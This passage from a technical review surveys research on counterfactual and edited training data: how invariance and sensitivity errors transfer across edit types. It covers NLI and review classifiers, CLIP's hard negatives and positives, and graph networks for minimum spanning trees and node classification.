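Joshi and He kept the SNLI training set at 1,400 examples and found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edits. Adding more edits of the same types helped less. Beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary SNLI data did better than edited data, and on BoolQ, more edits worsened performance on another question set. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also reports no advantage for edited data over a similar amount of ordinary data.

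The rewriting also strengthened a misleading link between negation and contradiction already present in ordinary SNLI, because workers often produced a contradiction by adding a word such as "not". One test appends the phrase "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, which leaves the label unchanged. Training on edited data made the model more prone to sensitivity errors on this test, with accuracy of 49.6%, compared with 57.5% after training on original data.

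Two methods try to make the edits more varied. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) retrieve naturally occurring text and have a language model use it to guide each edit. They report larger gains on data from new sources than other augmentation methods gave. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) allow larger, looser rewrites, which in some settings worked better than minimal ones written by people.

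### Edits written by language models

Language models can now rewrite texts far more cheaply than crowd workers, but someone still has to check whether the label has changed. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five models rewrite news articles, film-review sentences and SNLI pairs, using two prompting methods. Ninety people labelled samples of 45 edits for each combination of model, method and dataset. Based on these labels, the edits changed the class of 62–87% of the news articles, 42–73% of the review sentences and all of the SNLI pairs. The new label may not be the intended one, so even a rate of 100% doesn't guarantee correct training labels.

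Other models were poor substitutes for the human panel. Even the best judge models differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points. In one set of news edits, people found a changed topic in 80%, but a BERT model fine-tuned on the task gave a new label to only about 35%. On review sentences rewritten by the same generator, BERT found a changed sentiment in 85% and people in 62%. (These figures read the published differences as the human rate minus the judge's. The paper describes the opposite subtraction, which would put the judges above 100% on SNLI.)

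BERT seems to have made many invariance errors on the news edits and many sensitivity errors on the review sentences, and a classifier trained on its labels would learn from both kinds of error. Models fine-tuned on a dataset were the most accurate on its ordinary examples but often among the worst judges of edited ones. The most reliable judges had not been fine-tuned on the dataset and came from a different model family than the generator. Labels from judges that agreed more closely with people also tended to produce better classifiers.

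iFlip, a method described in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), has a language model edit a text to change its label. An edit succeeds if an existing classifier predicts the intended new label, and iFlip sends each failed edit back to the model with feedback. The smallest of the three language models tested succeeded on 96–99% of film reviews, depending on the type of feedback, but on only 56–66% of SNLI pairs in which it rewrote the premise.

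They then added the edits to a classifier's training data and tested it on ordinary texts and on the rewrites by Kaushik and colleagues' workers:

| Edits added to training | Film reviews, ordinary | Film reviews, rewritten | SNLI, ordinary | SNLI, rewritten premises |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 77.9% | 50.1% | 40.9% | 33.4% |
| Written by people | 92.7% | 91.3% | 42.3% | 50.9% |
| iFlip, feedback on important words | 93.1% | 90.1% | 39.0% | 27.0% |
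| iFlip, feedback in words | 90.7% | 72.0% | 40.4% | 30.9% |

On film reviews, training on the best machine-written edits worked almost as well as training on human ones. Sensitivity learned from a program's edits therefore carried over to people's edits, although the baseline had less training data. On SNLI premises, machine-written edits made the classifier worse, whereas human edits raised its score by 17 points. The SNLI baseline was weak, scoring 40.9% on ordinary examples in a three-class task.

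iFlip's success criterion may be part of the problem, because it depends on a classifier's prediction and not on the true label. A harmless edit that fools the classifier counts as a success. A real change of label that the classifier ignores counts as a failure, and the language model has to keep rewriting the text. The method therefore tends to discard the very examples that would be most useful against excessive invariance.

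### Captions with the same words in another order

CLIP is trained to pick the caption that fits an image from a batch of captions. Most of the others are unrelated to the image, so the model can usually find the right one from its words alone, without using their order. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) showed that most models of this type match images to captions almost as well after the words in the captions are shuffled.

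The models did poorly at telling a correct caption from a false one that differed only in word order. Given an image and two captions such as "the black jacket and the blue sky" and "the blue jacket and the black sky", CLIP chose the correct one 62% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues added hard negatives to the training. These are wrong captions made by reordering the words of the correct caption, so a model must use word order to reject them. The researchers also put similar images in the same batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, did better on relations and attributes, and other researchers soon developed variants that replace words as well as reordering them.

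#### Correct captions that the models reject

Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested how models trained on hard negatives score hard positives. A hard negative is a slightly edited caption that no longer fits the image, and a hard positive is one that still does. For a picture of brown grass, "blue grass" is a hard negative and "chestnut grass" a hard positive. One of the models gave "brown grass" a score of 0.152, "blue grass" 0.143 and "chestnut grass" 0.134. It ranked the original caption above the wrong one, as intended, but scored the correct rewording lowest.

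The test set contains about 56,000 images, each with an original caption, a hard negative and a hard positive. Some edits replace a word or phrase, and others swap two phrases. The usual score counts how often the model ranks the original caption above the hard negative. The strict score requires both correct captions, the original and the hard positive, to rank above the hard negative. Random guessing would get 50% on the usual score and 33% on the strict one.

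DAC-LLM, one of the models trained on hard negatives, scored 87.6% on replacements by the usual measure, compared with CLIP's 61.6%. On the strict measure, which also requires the model to accept a correct rewording, DAC-LLM scored 48.9% and CLIP 46.8%, so its lead shrank from 26 points to 2.1. Most other models trained on hard negatives kept more of their gains over CLIP.

The mechanism resembles the one that Joshi and He described for negation. Every edited caption in the training data is wrong, so a model can succeed by detecting that a caption has been edited. Kamath and colleagues therefore used the language model Llama 2 to write a hard positive for each of 591,753 captions and trained CLIP on originals, hard negatives and hard positives together:

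| Training edits | Replacements, usual score | Replacements, strict score | Swaps, usual score | Swaps, strict score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (CLIP) | 61.6% | 46.8% | 60.5% | 49.6% |
| Swaps, negatives only | 63.5% | 50.4% | 70.6% | 56.7% |
| Swaps, negatives and positives | 63.9% | 51.6% | 73.0% | 61.9% |
| Replacements, negatives only | 73.7% | 53.9% | 71.1% | 57.7% |
| Replacements, negatives and positives | 70.9% | 59.0% | 69.7% | 55.6% |
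| Both, negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 74.3% | 60.5% |
| Both, negatives and positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 73.2% | 61.1% |

In the table, sensitivity to wrong captions carried over from replacements to swaps. The model trained on replacements did as well on swaps as the model trained on swaps. Sensitivity hardly carried over from swaps to replacements. One reason for the difference may be that a swap amounts to two replacements.

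Hard positives helped mainly with their own kind of edit. Adding them raised the strict score by about 5 points on the kind used in training, but on the other kind it changed the score by only +1.2 and −2.1 points. (The models trained on one kind of negative alone come from earlier work, so other training details may also differ.)

Kamath and colleagues conclude that excessive sensitivity transfers between kinds of edit but improved invariance does not. Their results support the claim about invariance better than the claim about sensitivity. They measure excessive sensitivity as the share of images for which a model ranks one of two correct captions above the hard negative and the other below it. On swaps, this share averaged 23.2% for models trained on replacements, compared with 21.7% for CLIP. On replacements, it was 20.7% for models trained on swaps, below CLIP's 23.2%.

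Training on hard positives alone produced the opposite fault. The model learned that edits never matter, and its usual score on replacements fell to 58.5%, below CLIP's. Ordinary paraphrases are not a substitute for hard positives. When SVLC, another model trained on hard negatives, was also trained on paraphrases, its strict score on replacements stayed near 45% and its score on swaps fell from 61.6% to 45.4%. Paraphrases differ from the original in many ways at once, so they don't teach a model that a small edit can be harmless. Even with hard positives, the best models remained far behind people, who scored 97% on replacements and 100% on swaps.

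#### Later work on captions

Newer methods combine correct captions and hard negatives in different ways. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives each training image four correct captions and one hard negative. *Decoupled Global-Local Alignment for Improving Compositional Understanding* (2025) uses a language model to generate roughly two million hard negatives, instructing it to change the meaning clearly so that correct captions aren't treated as wrong. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) trains CLIP to represent a caption and its paraphrase similarly. Using five paraphrases per caption instead of one added little, but this doesn't show whether using more kinds of edit would help.

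Evaluation has also begun to cover both faults. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures how much a harmless paraphrase changes the model's score and how often a false caption scores lower than the original. (It calls the first quantity "invariance error", although a large value indicates too much sensitivity.)

Recent models still change some answers when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports tests of nine medical and general models on questions about medical images. The share of paraphrases that changed an answer varied elevenfold between models. The paraphrases that changed answers most often, 25–35% of the time, turned a question about whether something was present into one about whether it was absent, or the reverse, without changing its meaning.

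### Graphs with a provably correct answer

Conversely, a network trained to ignore harmless edits can also ignore similar edits that matter. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* found this problem in networks that work on graphs.

The task is to find a minimum spanning tree. Given a set of points joined by edges, each with a cost, the tree is the cheapest selection of edges that connects all the points. The network labels each edge as inside or outside the tree. If all costs differ, an edge is outside exactly when it is the most expensive edge on some loop. This rule makes it possible to design three edits with known effects:

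- Attaching a new piece of graph by one edge creates no loop through the old part, so every old label stays correct.
- Attaching a new piece by two edges creates a loop through old and new parts. If an old edge that costs 7 lies on this loop and all the other edges cost less, it drops out of the tree.
- Lowering the cost of an unused old edge far enough brings it into the tree and pushes another old edge out. Nothing is attached.

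The main network is a graph transformer trained on graphs with 16 points. Invariance training showed it attachments by one edge and taught it to keep its old predictions, through correct labels, a penalty on changed predictions or a loss on its internal representations. It never saw an edit that changed an answer. The table gives averages over three training runs, on 16-point graphs with 16-point attachments. The last two columns show how often the network changed its prediction for at least one edge whose correct label had changed:

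| Training | Prediction changed by harmless attachment | Response to two-edge attachment | Response to changed cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Harmless attachments with correct labels | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| The same, with a strong penalty | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% |
| Strong penalty only | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |
| Loss on representations, low weight | 2.02% | 79.0% | 99.5% |

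Invariance training reduced the errors it targeted but made the networks miss a fifth to a third of the attachments that changed an answer. Training on correctly labelled examples alone caused much of this problem, so the penalty cannot be the only cause. The networks had become less sensitive to attached material in general, but not to changed costs.

The harm was clearer on 64-point graphs, which are larger than those used in training. After training with correct labels and the strong penalty, the response to two-edge attachments fell from 69.7% to 33.9%, and the response to changed costs from 95.3% to 84.0%. Accuracy on unedited graphs also fell.

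This trade-off is avoidable on this task. A program can split a graph into blocks so that every loop lies within one block. When the ordinary network was run on each block separately, harmless attachments never changed a prediction, and the response to two-edge attachments was 98.1%. This method works only for tasks that can be divided in this way. It also recovered little of the sensitivity that invariance training had removed, raising the response from 68.9% to 73.4% for the network trained with labels and the strong penalty.

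The two answer-changing edits differ in more than whether they attach something. For example, the two-edge attachments use unusually low-weight connecting edges, so the results do not prove that attachment alone explains the difference. The study suggests training on harmless and answer-changing attachments together as a remedy, but did not test this. It is also unknown whether the resulting sensitivity would extend to new kinds of edit.

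### Over-robustness in graph networks

Many graph networks classify each point in a graph, such as a paper in a citation network, from its features and its neighbours. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, asked how often such a network keeps its prediction after edits to the edges have changed the correct class. People can't easily tell by looking at a graph whether an edit has changed the correct class, so they generated graphs by a known rule and used the Bayes classifier for that rule as the oracle.

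Each graph had 1,000 points in two classes. Points of the same class were about four times as likely to be connected as points of different classes. The researchers controlled how much the features of the two classes overlapped. For 46.8% of points in one setting, connecting the point to three members of the other class was enough to change its most probable class.

For a network $f$ and the Bayes classifier $g$, they define over-robustness as

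$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

$R(f)$ is the average number of edge changes through which the network keeps its prediction, relative to each point's number of neighbours. $R(f,g)$ includes only the changes that also leave the Bayes classifier's prediction the same. Suppose a point has 10 neighbours and the network keeps its prediction through 10 edge changes, but the most probable class switches at the eighth. Then $R(f)=10/10$ and $R(f,g)=7/10$, so the over-robustness is $1-0.7=0.3$, which means that 30% of the measured robustness consists of invariance errors.

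All the graph networks tested were over-robust when the edges mattered for the class. For a graph convolutional network, a common design that averages over neighbours, measured over-robustness was 30.3% in a setting with weak features. It was 11.4% under a stronger attack, which finds changes that fool the network sooner, so the measure depends on the attack as well as the network.

Over-robustness in graph classifiers can be reduced with label propagation, which spreads the known labels of training points along the edges and combines them with the network's predictions. This reduced over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy, and it often improved robustness to sensitivity attacks. Label propagation involves no training on edited graphs, so it cannot overfit to a particular edit. It makes the prediction depend more directly on the classes of a point's neighbours,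 which help determine the correct answer in these graphs. The attacks changed only edges, so the effect of label propagation when a point's features change was not tested.

Gosch and colleagues also proved that accuracy and robustness do not conflict in this setting if the Bayes classifier decides which edits change the class. But no one knows the Bayes classifier for real graphs. In the citation network Cora-ML, half of the predictions for points with a single neighbour stayed the same after more than ten edge changes, which suggests over-robustness but cannot confirm it.

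### How far sensitivity carries over

In these experiments, models mainly applied what they learned from edits to other edits of a similar form, whether or not those edits had the same effect on the label. Models trained on inserted words became worse at detecting negation, and graph networks trained to ignore harmless attachments also ignored important ones. But sensitivity carried over from replaced words to swapped words in captions, and from machine-written film reviews to human-written ones, so transfer is possible when the kinds of edit overlap enough.

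Training data should contain harmless and label-changing edits of the same form, so that the form alone doesn't reveal the label. The caption experiments support this directly. They also show that the benefit may not carry over to other forms, so at least one kind of edit must be reserved for testing.

There is almost no evidence on whether learned sensitivity carries over to other changes in image classifiers. Rauter and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained on digits edited by a program and tested on digits edited by hand, but both kinds of edit turned one digit into another under a similar pixel bound. As of late 2026, no one seems to have trained a classifier on photographs edited to change their class, then tested it on a different kind of class change and on edits by the same image generator that leave the class unchanged.
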